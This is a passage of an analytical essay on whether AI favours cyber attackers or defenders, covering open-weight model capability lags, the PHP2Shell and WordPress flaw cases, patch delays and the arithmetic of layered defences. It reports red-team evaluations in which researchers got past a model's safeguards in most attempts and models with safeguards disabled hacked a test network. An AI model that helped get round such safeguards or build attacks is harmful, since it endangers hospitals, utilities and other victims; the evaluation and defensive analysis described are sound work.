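The UK's AISI compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks. CAISI, a US government testing centre, made a similar comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed the newer GLM-5.3 on a combined index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI.

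| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, longer attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

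The delay seems to be shrinking, since AISI had earlier measured it at 6 to 10 months. It is longest on the extended attacks, which most resemble a real operation.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, may have kept its lead for an even shorter time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 too can build complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

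These figures suggest that restricting a model gives defenders about half a year. That helps a company that can update its software in days, but it is much less help to a water utility, which may replace its controllers once in twenty years. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should put more effort into defence.

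In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) offers some evidence that the loss of this barrier is bearable. He had written that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 became public, and that an open Mythos would have brought "an acceleration" in incidents but no sudden jump in risk. A run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October then made him nervous about the claim, though he largely stood by it. Criminals can try out a new tool in a month or two, but that is too short a time to learn much about sabotage, which has taken the best teams years to prepare.

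### Whom can governments deter?

Deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose and expect others to identify them. China, for example, has trade, territory and armed forces at risk. Martin doubts that deterrence restrains terrorist groups with nihilistic aims, which have long wanted powerful cyber tools but never got them.

A simple calculation shows why the number of capable groups matters. Suppose that each of *N* groups has the same yearly chance *a* of attempting a catastrophic attack, that a share *s* of attempts succeed, and that the groups act independently. The chance of at least one success in a year is

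1 − (1 − *as*)^*N*

If five cautious states each have a 0.1% chance per year of attempting an attack that always works, the yearly chance of at least one successful attack is about 0.5%. Adding 50 reckless groups, each with a 1% yearly chance of trying, raises it to about 5% if one in ten of their attempts works and about 23% if half do. These inputs are invented, but they show that many reckless groups can pose a greater risk than a few states even when most of their attempts fail. The risk also depends heavily on *s*, the chance that an attempt works, which good defences and recovery plans can reduce without deterring anyone.

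Access to hacking tools had begun to spread before AI. About 100 countries have bought commercial hacking software, up from 80 in 2023, according to British figures reported by SOFX (2026). Most of it is for spying, and governments can at least threaten other governments with retaliation. AI could spread access further, to groups with no territory and few assets to threaten.

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Bruce Schneier worries that AI gives dangerous abilities to people without professional training. People used to spend years acquiring these skills, and he thinks they picked up a profession's moral code along the way. The argument is plausible, but training may restrain people less than he assumes. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamist extremists.

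Attribution may get harder too. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models, because the companies that run them watch for abuse and can block accounts. A group that runs a model on its own computers leaves no record with those companies, and code written by a widely used model may reveal less about the attackers than Stuxnet's variable names did. Governments can still stop attackers they cannot deter, but they have to find them first. In 2015 an American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who worked for Islamic State.

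### What happens when agents replace people

Odlyzko's account depends on slow, fallible people on both sides, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can replace many of them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects privately run agents to help with many jobs in the criminal economy. He describes one person managing a team of hacking agents that break into a victim's network and move through it with only occasional supervision. A gang of three with such agents has fewer members than Conti had who might quarrel, boast or talk to the police, but it still has to launder money, and its agents also make mistakes.

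Changes on the defenders' side could matter more. Today, a forged invoice fails if a clerk finds it odd and phones the supplier. If an AI agent reads the invoice, confirms the order with the supplier's agent and pays, the attacker may only have to fool software. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that agents' failures can cause harm before anyone can intervene. It also notes that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, although evidence from systems in real use is limited.

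Britain's flight plan system has already failed like this with ordinary software. The backup was a copy of the main system and could not help, so the recovery relied on staff, who worked differently from the software. A company that uses one agent to check another based on the same model has the same kind of backup as the flight plan system did.

Martin is right that keeping people able to take over is a choice, but it costs money every year and seems wasteful until something breaks. Staff also lose skills they do not use. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their ability to handle an emergency. An office that has handed its work to AI agents will face the same problem, probably without a regulator to insist on practice.

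### A pandemic cannot be restored from backup

Even if all these supports hold for computers, they may not protect people against other uses of AI. Maersk could wipe 4,000 servers and start again, but deaths in a pandemic can't be reversed. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Other cybersecurity remedies also work less well against disease. Companies switched off their computers to escape NotPetya, but countries had to close schools and workplaces to slow Covid. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines overnight. The first Covid vaccines came into general use about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time. Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that protection against bioterrorism differs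 little from protection against natural pandemics. If so, the experience of Covid gives reason to worry about how well such protection would work.

Biological attacks, like Stuxnet, are difficult to carry out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody died, because the cult had used a strain meant for vaccines. Bengio and colleagues list equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as obstacles that novices still face.

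In their chapter on biological and chemical weapons, they don't judge whether AI favours attackers or defenders. They say the balance in cybersecurity can change, because both sides can use the same abilities. In biology, they report that AI's abilities are growing but that the effects are uncertain. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virus laboratory procedures. Early studies of whether AI helps novices with harmless stand-ins for weapons work found little or no benefit, but a more recent one found that it helped substantially compared with internet access alone. Researchers have also used AI to design a working virus, though it infects only bacteria. In one survey of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3% had any safeguards.

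The same chapter lists defences, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Most must still be widely adopted before they can protect many people. In network security, by contrast, the means of recovery mostly existed before the worst attacks.

### Buterin's case for building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers this objection in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposes that people deliberately speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, an approach he calls d/acc. His examples include software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws, local power and communications that keep working when national networks fail, and air filters, early detection and faster vaccines against disease. He prefers this to giving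 a few institutions control of dangerous technology, because everyone would then have to trust them.

Several partial defences can together stop an epidemic that none of them could stop alone. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, the outbreak shrinks only when defences prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. For *R* = 3, that is two thirds. Air cleaning that prevented half of infections would lower *R* to 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading. A second measure that independently prevented half of the rest would lower *R* to 0.75, and the outbreak would die out. Air cleaning also works against viruses that nobody has identified yet, while patches and vaccines usually work only against known threats.

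Buterin applied the argument to AI attackers in 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a hostile AI system eventually kills most people with biological weapons. He objected that in the scenario the attacker gains astonishing technology while everyone else's defences barely improve. Tabarrok made the same objection to the pessimists.

The main weakness of this approach is that defences spread slowly. An air filter, like a software patch, protects only the place where someone has installed it, and few governments made clean indoor air compulsory even after Covid. Buterin accepts that defences might come too late. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give defenders time to catch up.

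## Does faster discovery of software flaws help attackers or defenders?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI tools to search the same code for vulnerabilities, faster and more cheaply than people can. Defenders can patch the flaws they find, but a flaw that attackers find first is a zero-day, which they can exploit before a patch exists. Whether more searching helps attackers or defenders depends on how thorough the search becomes and how many machines get the patches.

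### When both sides search the same code

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the standard account. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both invest more in ground invasions or the search for software flaws, the growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. They compare this to building a wall along a country's border. A wall along half the border is not much use, because an invader can go round it. A complete wall costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful, even if the invader's budget doubles too.

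For software, their model gives the number of zero-days that attackers can expect to hold:

zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attackers' and defenders' efforts, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The first factor is the number of flaws attackers find, and the rest of the formula is the share of flaws defenders miss.

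Faster discovery can help attackers at first and defenders later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. On average, attackers then know of 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that defenders have missed. That is 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1, 25 when *p* is 0.5, and about 1 when *p* is 0.99.

When *p* is 0.1, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Of the ten flaws that attackers find, defenders have found only one on average. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws therefore does defenders little good. His argument fails once both sides find most of the flaws.

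Some conflicts never reach this turning point. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that if both sides kept adding missiles, a warship would keep getting easier to hit, because it cannot fill the sky with interceptors. Software is like the border wall only if defenders can find nearly all of its flaws.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. If their discoveries have a correlation of *r*, attackers hold 100*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) zero-days, so a correlation of 0.6 would cut the peak from 25 to 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous because this overlap could offset the attackers' early advantage.

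Another assumption, that programmers add no new flaws during the search, is false. They add flaws all the time, and AI tools now help them write much more code. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

### Patches that reach only some machines

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In practice, attackers can still use it on every machine that lacks the patch. If each patch reaches a share *c* of machines, the average machine has 100*p*(1 − *cp*) usable flaws. The table extends the illustration to three values of *c*.

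| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Patches reach all machines | Patches reach 70% | Patches reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 30 | 50 |

When patches reach 70% of machines, a nearly complete search leaves about 30 usable flaws on the average machine instead of one. More searching helps defenders only once *p* passes 1/(2*c*), here about 0.71, and then only slightly. If patches reach half the machines or fewer, more searching by both sides always helps attackers.

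The average also hides large differences between owners. If the same 30% of machines never get patches, each of them has 99 usable flaws, while every other machine has about one. Better discovery then makes careful owners safer and leaves careless ones worse off.

The balance between attackers and defenders depends on more than finding and patching flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose their targets, their goals and when to strike, and the organisations they face have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running reliably. Defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, can recover from damage, and outnumber the attackers. The arguments for attackers include the claim that they need only one success, while those for defenders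 include the claim that attackers must get through every defence. Both claims can be true, because a single flaw may let an intruder in but seldom leads straight to anything valuable.

Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so no single answer covers all hacking. The overall balance would also be hard to measure. Lohn notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of about a million.

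### How well AI finds, fixes and exploits flaws

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a large public test of automated defence called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code from real projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Early news reports gave 77% and 61% for the final because DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws.

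The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. This was a serious gap, because most operating systems and much other basic software are written in C. The contest is more than a year old, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

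These percentages may not carry over to other software. DARPA knew how many flaws it had planted, but nobody knows how many Windows or Linux has, so nobody can tell how close defenders are to finding them all. The 86% also combines the work of seven systems, and a company that used only one would have found a smaller share.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure their software. In the 100-flaw illustration, suppose this access raises the defenders' chance of finding each flaw to 90% while the attackers' chance stays at 50%. Attackers then hold 5 zero-days instead of 25. When they get an equally good tool, the number rises to 9, so the head start still helps defenders later. But openly available models tend to catch up within about half a year, so Glasswing's members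 had only a few months to search their code and distribute patches before attackers had similar tools.

Mythos may have improved the exploitation of software flaws more than their discovery. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In one test, Mythos succeeded in one of ten attempts to reproduce a Chrome flaw that attackers had used in 2024. Outside researchers had tried to reproduce it for a year and failed.

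If AI helps more with exploiting flaws than with finding them, that favours attackers, because they need a working exploit, while programmers can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Working exploits also help defenders somewhat, by showing overworked maintainers which reported bugs to fix first.

### From patch to exploit in hours

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with the old ones. Building an attack this way used to take skilled people days or months, partly because modern operating systems make memory errors hard to exploit. AI can now do much of this work. In one case, a model built a Firefox attack from published fixes at a cost of about $1,000.

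Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, used AI to find a flaw in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. The flaw let a stranger take over a site without logging in. The search cost about $25, according to the security vendor Pixee (2026), while brokers pay up to half a million dollars for a reliable attack of this kind. WordPress released a patch on 17 July 2026, and the security firm Brandefense estimates that a working exploit was public less than six hours later.

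WordPress also forced automatic updates, which is about the fastest way to distribute a patch. Searchlight Cyber reports that the updates reached a large share of sites but that millions stayed vulnerable. Pixee writes that decoy sites run by the security firm watchTowr recorded tens of thousands of attempted attacks, and that attackers created more than 100 secret accounts on those sites. For comparison, the SQL Slammer worm appeared six months after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, and WannaCry appeared two months after the patch for its flaw.

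Some neglected sites escaped because versions of WordPress older than 6.8 did not have the flaws, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Programmers had introduced the flaws while adding to recent versions, so updating had made sites less safe for a while. Skipping updates is still a bad strategy because old versions have their own flaws, but the case shows that the supply of flaws is not fixed.

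Sometimes attackers find the flaw first. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw in cPanel, a program that many hosting companies use to manage websites. The head of one hosting company said the company had seen attempts to exploit the flaw on 23 February, about 64 days before cPanel's public warning. Other statements do not entirely fit that timeline. A company that installed the patch within an hour of the warning could still have had intruders in its systems for two months.

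### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in it, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that weeks later, researchers at Google's security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second critical one, using the same OpenAI model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Garfinkel and Dafoe said this kind of overlap would favour defenders, though this is only one case.

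The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a web server without a password. They affected every PHP version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Criminals with similar knowledge could therefore have found the flaws too.

A flaw can remain unfixed long after it is found. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that some of PHP's maintainers had known about one bug for two years. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said that a shortage of specialists and the need to reach consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). If AI found more bugs, these maintainers' backlog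 would grow unless someone also paid people to review and release the fixes.

OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that it spent two months coordinating maintainers, researchers and security providers such as Cloudflare so that protections would be ready before the PHP vulnerabilities were announced. Word leaked one day before the planned disclosure, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, and PHP released its fixes early, on 21 October. Secret preparation protects more people when more organisations take part, but each of them could also leak the secret.

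Attackers may have started earlier. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a request resembling an exploit reached the security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the patch. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch, but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

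British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down some supporting services until it could patch them. Even organisations that wanted to act at once had trouble. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that they had installed it.

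By the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had publicly reported mass exploitation, or even a confirmed break-in at a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had blamed PHP2Shell for an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* does cite a Dutch laboratory that had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Another researcher saw 35 attacks succeed, but only on decoys that he had made easy to exploit.

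Attackers apparently struggled to write an exploit that worked on many differently configured servers. That obstacle may not last long. The security firm Trail of Bits had already built, but kept private, an exploit that its chief executive described as "production-grade", working against standard configurations under normal load.

Later reports were mixed. Ferreira's article of 4 November carried the headline claim that the exploit "ravages servers". On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in SecurityWeek's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw that reopened the same attack route, which the first round of fixes had not fully closed. By 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

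The defenders found the flaws through paid audits, had two months to prepare and got help from some of the world's largest technology companies. They avoided a disaster, at least in the first week, but still had to release the fixes in a hurry. A volunteer maintaining a program alone would probably get much less help.

OpenAI expects AI to find many more bugs, and after the PHP case it published a five-stage plan for handling them. Under the plan, a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). However, the plan does not give maintainers more time or staff.

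### The cost of patching in a hurry

Patches can break things, so careful organisations test them before installing them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, meant to protect Windows machines, crashed about 8.5 million of them and grounded thousands of flights.

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If patches arrive ten times as often, organisations must either spend much more on testing or accept more outages like the NSA's.

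### Who can keep up?

Robin Hanson expects most organisations to fall behind for a few years. He writes on Overcoming Bias that security experts have told him holes in insecure systems are much easier to find and use than to patch. Software firms would want to rewrite their products, but this would take time because AI has had few examples of secure software to learn from. Meanwhile, companies would withdraw products or remove features they could not defend. One reader replied that his firm was planning for all its internet-connected PCs to be down for months.

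Something like this happened in the PHP emergency, when organisations protected themselves by switching services off, but the shutdowns were short and most of the web kept working. Hanson's claim that patching is the harder task also needs qualifying. The DARPA systems wrote patches in under an hour, but reviewing and testing patches and installing them on every machine takes weeks or months.

Some security specialists are more optimistic about big software makers. They say companies such as Microsoft and Mozilla have dealt with a steady supply of zero-days for more than twenty years, could handle ten or even a hundred times as many for a limited period, and can use the same AI tools to check new code before releasing it. On this view, the surge in discoveries will pass, but attackers will keep turning patches into exploits quickly, so every future patch will start a race between them and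 the owners of the machines that need it.

Hospitals and small firms are in a worse position. An official at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, said the health sector takes 491 days on average to patch software (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*). She called regional hospital chains and similar institutions "target rich, but cyber poor". Some medical devices need long safety checks after any change, and many small firms have nobody responsible for installing updates.

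Comparing an exploit that takes 60 days to build with one that takes six hours shows whom faster exploits hurt most, assuming that an owner is exposed from the moment an exploit exists until the patch is installed.

| Time the owner takes to patch | Exposure if the exploit takes 60 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | none | 18 hours |
| 14 days | none | almost 14 days |
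| 491 days | 431 days | almost 491 days |

Faster exploits most affect the company that patches within two weeks, because that is no longer fast enough to keep it safe. The hospital was already exposed most of the time, so its risk grows mainly because attackers have more flaws to choose from. If its software gets two serious patches a month and each takes 491 days to install, about 32 are missing at any moment. With 20 patches a month, more than 300 are missing.

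The number of break-ins those missing patches lead to also depends on the attackers. Criminals have always used only a small fraction of known flaws, and they need only one reliable way into a hospital, so ten times as many flaws may not lead to ten times as many attacks. But a hospital with 300 unpatched flaws is much more likely to have one that a particular intruder's tools can exploit. Network segmentation and other layers of defence can still stop an intruder who gets in.

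These forecasts seem to apply to different groups. Large cloud services can install a patch everywhere within hours, so finding more flaws may soon help them. Hanson's bad years are most likely for organisations with old software and few staff, and for programs that a few volunteers maintain. These organisations include hospitals and water utilities, so their problems could harm many people even if most of the internet becomes safer.

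### Can safer software end the race?

A more lasting remedy is to write software with far fewer flaws. Hanson notes that programmers have known for decades how to make fairly secure software but have usually been in too much of a hurry to do it.

About 70% of security flaws in programs written in C and similar languages come from mistakes in handling memory, such as using memory after the program has released it. Languages like Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Both PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors, so a PHP engine written in Rust would probably have avoided them. The WordPress flaws were of other kinds. One let attackers insert their own commands into database queries, which Rust does not prevent.

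AI has made rewriting software much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. At that rate, rewriting the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines, would take a little over two years, or about a month if 27 such projects ran in parallel.

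Rewriting Linux in Rust would be harder than this suggests. Much of the kernel controls specific hardware, so engineers would have to test the new code on thousands of devices. This low-level code also often needs Rust's "unsafe" mode, which turns off some of the language's protections. A rewrite can also copy the original's logical errors and add new ones.

In formal verification, engineers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code matches it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers also proved that it keeps programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission. In a DARPA project, hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls, because seL4 kept the parts separate.

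The kernel has only about 10,500 lines of code and cost roughly $350 to $400 a line, about $4 million in total. At the same price per line, verifying the Linux kernel would cost $14 billion to $16 billion, and probably more, because the cost of proofs rises faster than the size of the program. But those prices are for human labour, and AI has become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. If AI cut the cost by 99%, verifying Linux would cost around $150 million, which the companies that depend on it could easily afford.

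People still have to specify what the program should do, and a proof cannot show that they left out an important danger. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as specified, which is not always true. And verified code cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

New phones and cloud services could get safer software within a few years. Older equipment will take longer, because its owner has to replace it or its maker has to supply an update. A hospital that needs more than a year to install a patch will probably take at least as long to replace its scanners.

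## Can layered defences hold against large numbers of AI attackers?

Old equipment will keep some of its flaws for years, so its owners need other layers of defence to stop an intruder who gets in. Such layers have mostly worked against automated attacks because those attacks repeat themselves, but attacks by AI agents may vary much more.

### Many copies of one attack

WannaCry reached millions of computers, and every copy used the same exploit against the same file-sharing protocol, as MalwareTech describes. A machine with Microsoft's patch was therefore safe from every copy. Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that this is typical of worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). If a target's defences stop one attempt, they usually stop all of them.

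Human intruders vary their methods, but there are few skilled ones and they get tired. With enough computing power, one person could run thousands of AI agents that each try a different route, or that read the error message after a failure and try something else. Lohn set out to calculate how many extra defences would offset that increase in attempts.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a network has *n* layers, such as passwords, a firewall, antivirus software and limits on what each account can do. Each layer fails against a given attack with probability *p*. If the layers fail independently of one another, the chance that one attack gets past all of them is *p*ⁿ. The chance that every one of *N* independent attacks fails is then (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

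1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*

Lohn's example has ten weak layers, each of which fails 43% of the time. Even so, an attack gets past all ten only about once in 4,600 attempts, so the chance that any of five attacks succeeds is 0.1%.

If the number of attacks rose a millionfold to 5 million, about 1,080 would get through ten layers. But each extra layer stops 57% of the attacks that reach it, so adding 17 more would cut the number that get through by a factor of about 1.7 million and bring the risk that any attack gets through back below 0.1%. Lohn concludes that a small increase in the number or quality of defences can make up for an exponential increase in attacks.

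The same arithmetic works against defenders if AI makes attacks more effective as well as more common. If the failure rate of each layer rises from 43% to 60%, about five of the 5 million attacks get past all 27 layers, and the chance of a breach is 99%. If each layer fails 90% of the time, offsetting a millionfold increase in attacks takes about 131 extra layers, compared with 17 at a 43% failure rate.

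Few organisations could run even 27 layers. Lohn acknowledges that each layer may slow down work, annoy users or cost money. He also notes that a web server open to the public may have few defences, such as a filter in front of it and a check on what visitors type in. At the 43% failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of five attacks gets past two layers. The result is therefore most reassuring for large corporate networks, where the valuable data is many steps away from the internet.

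### Attackers who learn from failure

Layers can also protect a network by slowing intruders down. Even if an intruder could eventually break every layer, security staff may find and remove the intruder first. Lohn models this with a detection rate λ and a time τ that the attacker needs to break each layer, so the chance of getting through all *n* layers unnoticed is e^(−λτ*n*).

If AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor, λτ does not change, although attackers can make more attempts each week. A speed-up on just one side matters far more. When λτ is 1, 21 layers keep the chance that any of a million attacks succeeds below 0.1%. If only the attackers then become twice as fast, about 28 of the million attacks succeed, and the network needs 42 layers to be as safe as before.

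Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack. Encrypting a hard drive takes the same time whether a person or an AI gives the command, and an attacker who sends a phishing email still has to wait for someone to open it. Intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can also slow everyone down by limiting file transfers, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions, much like the speed bumps Odlyzko recommended.

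An agent that learns is a harder opponent than one that makes a single attempt. In another version of the model, each attacker keeps trying to break a layer until it succeeds, and that layer then stays broken for that attacker. Every failed attempt has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker, in which case the defenders throw the attacker out and repair the damage. Breaking all *n* layers takes *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts on average. Lohn therefore puts the chance that at least one of *N* attackers finishes unnoticed at

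1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*))^*N*

He works this out for 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, where each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of being noticed. The formula gives a risk of just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would nearly double that risk, while doubling the number of layers would cut it to about two in 100 million.

The 5% figure is much too low because the formula assumes every attacker needs exactly the average number of failed attempts, 285. Some will need fewer, and with 100,000 attackers, whether a breach happens depends on the luckiest ones. At these odds, an attacker breaks any one layer unnoticed about 51% of the time. Breaking 15 in a row happens about once in 22,000 campaigns, so four or five of the 100,000 attackers would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

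Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because 22 layers are enough to bring the risk back below 5%. But a defender who relied on the published figure and used only 15 layers would almost certainly suffer a breach.

The model also leaves out cooperation between attackers. Lohn reasons that they would be reluctant to share what they learn, in case defenders were listening. That is plausible for rival gangs, but a thousand agents run by one person can share their discoveries privately. The model also omits a similar benefit for defenders, who can change a password after catching one agent and lock out every other agent that had found it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly defenders make repairs.

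If nobody is watching, *d* is zero, and in this model every attacker eventually gets in, however many layers there are. A recent test came close to that situation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI, the British institute, built with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

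KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The models had no passwords, but a configuration mistake let them reach more of the internal network from the outset than AISI had planned. The network had no security team, so the test could not show whether the models would have avoided detection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. The result is strong evidence that good layers of defence alone won't keep out the best models, which makes detection much more important.

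### One account that opens everything

The multiplication in Lohn's formulas is valid only if the layers fail independently, and in real networks they often don't. An administrator's account may be able to switch off the antivirus software, change the firewall, delete the logs and erase the backups. An intruder who steals that account's password gets past all of these defences together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several supposedly separate defences at once. A flaw in software that several layers share can have the same effect.

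Suppose there is a probability *q* that the network has such a shortcut and that attackers find it. The chance of a breach becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*]

The risk can't fall below *q*, however many layers the defenders add. If *q* is 1%, the ten layers in Lohn's example give a risk of 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and a thousand layers would still leave a risk of 1%.

Large numbers of attackers can increase *q*. If each attack has a small independent chance of finding a shortcut, for example by trying the right leaked password, the chance that at least one finds it rises quickly with *N*. The table compares these cases, assuming each layer fails 43% of the time.

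| Layers and attacks | Risk if the layers are independent | Risk with a fixed 1% chance of a shortcut | Risk if each attack has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, 5 attacks | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 27 layers, 5 million attacks | 0.06% | 1.1% | 99% |
| 50 layers, 5 million attacks | almost 0 | 1% | 99% |

In the last column, the 17 layers that were supposed to cancel out a millionfold increase in attacks make almost no difference. Adding layers can therefore offset an increase in attacks only until shortcuts become the main danger. After that, the money for another layer would do more good if spent on removing a shortcut, for example by giving each system its own administrator account, requiring a physical key to log in, or keeping a backup that no account on the network can delete.

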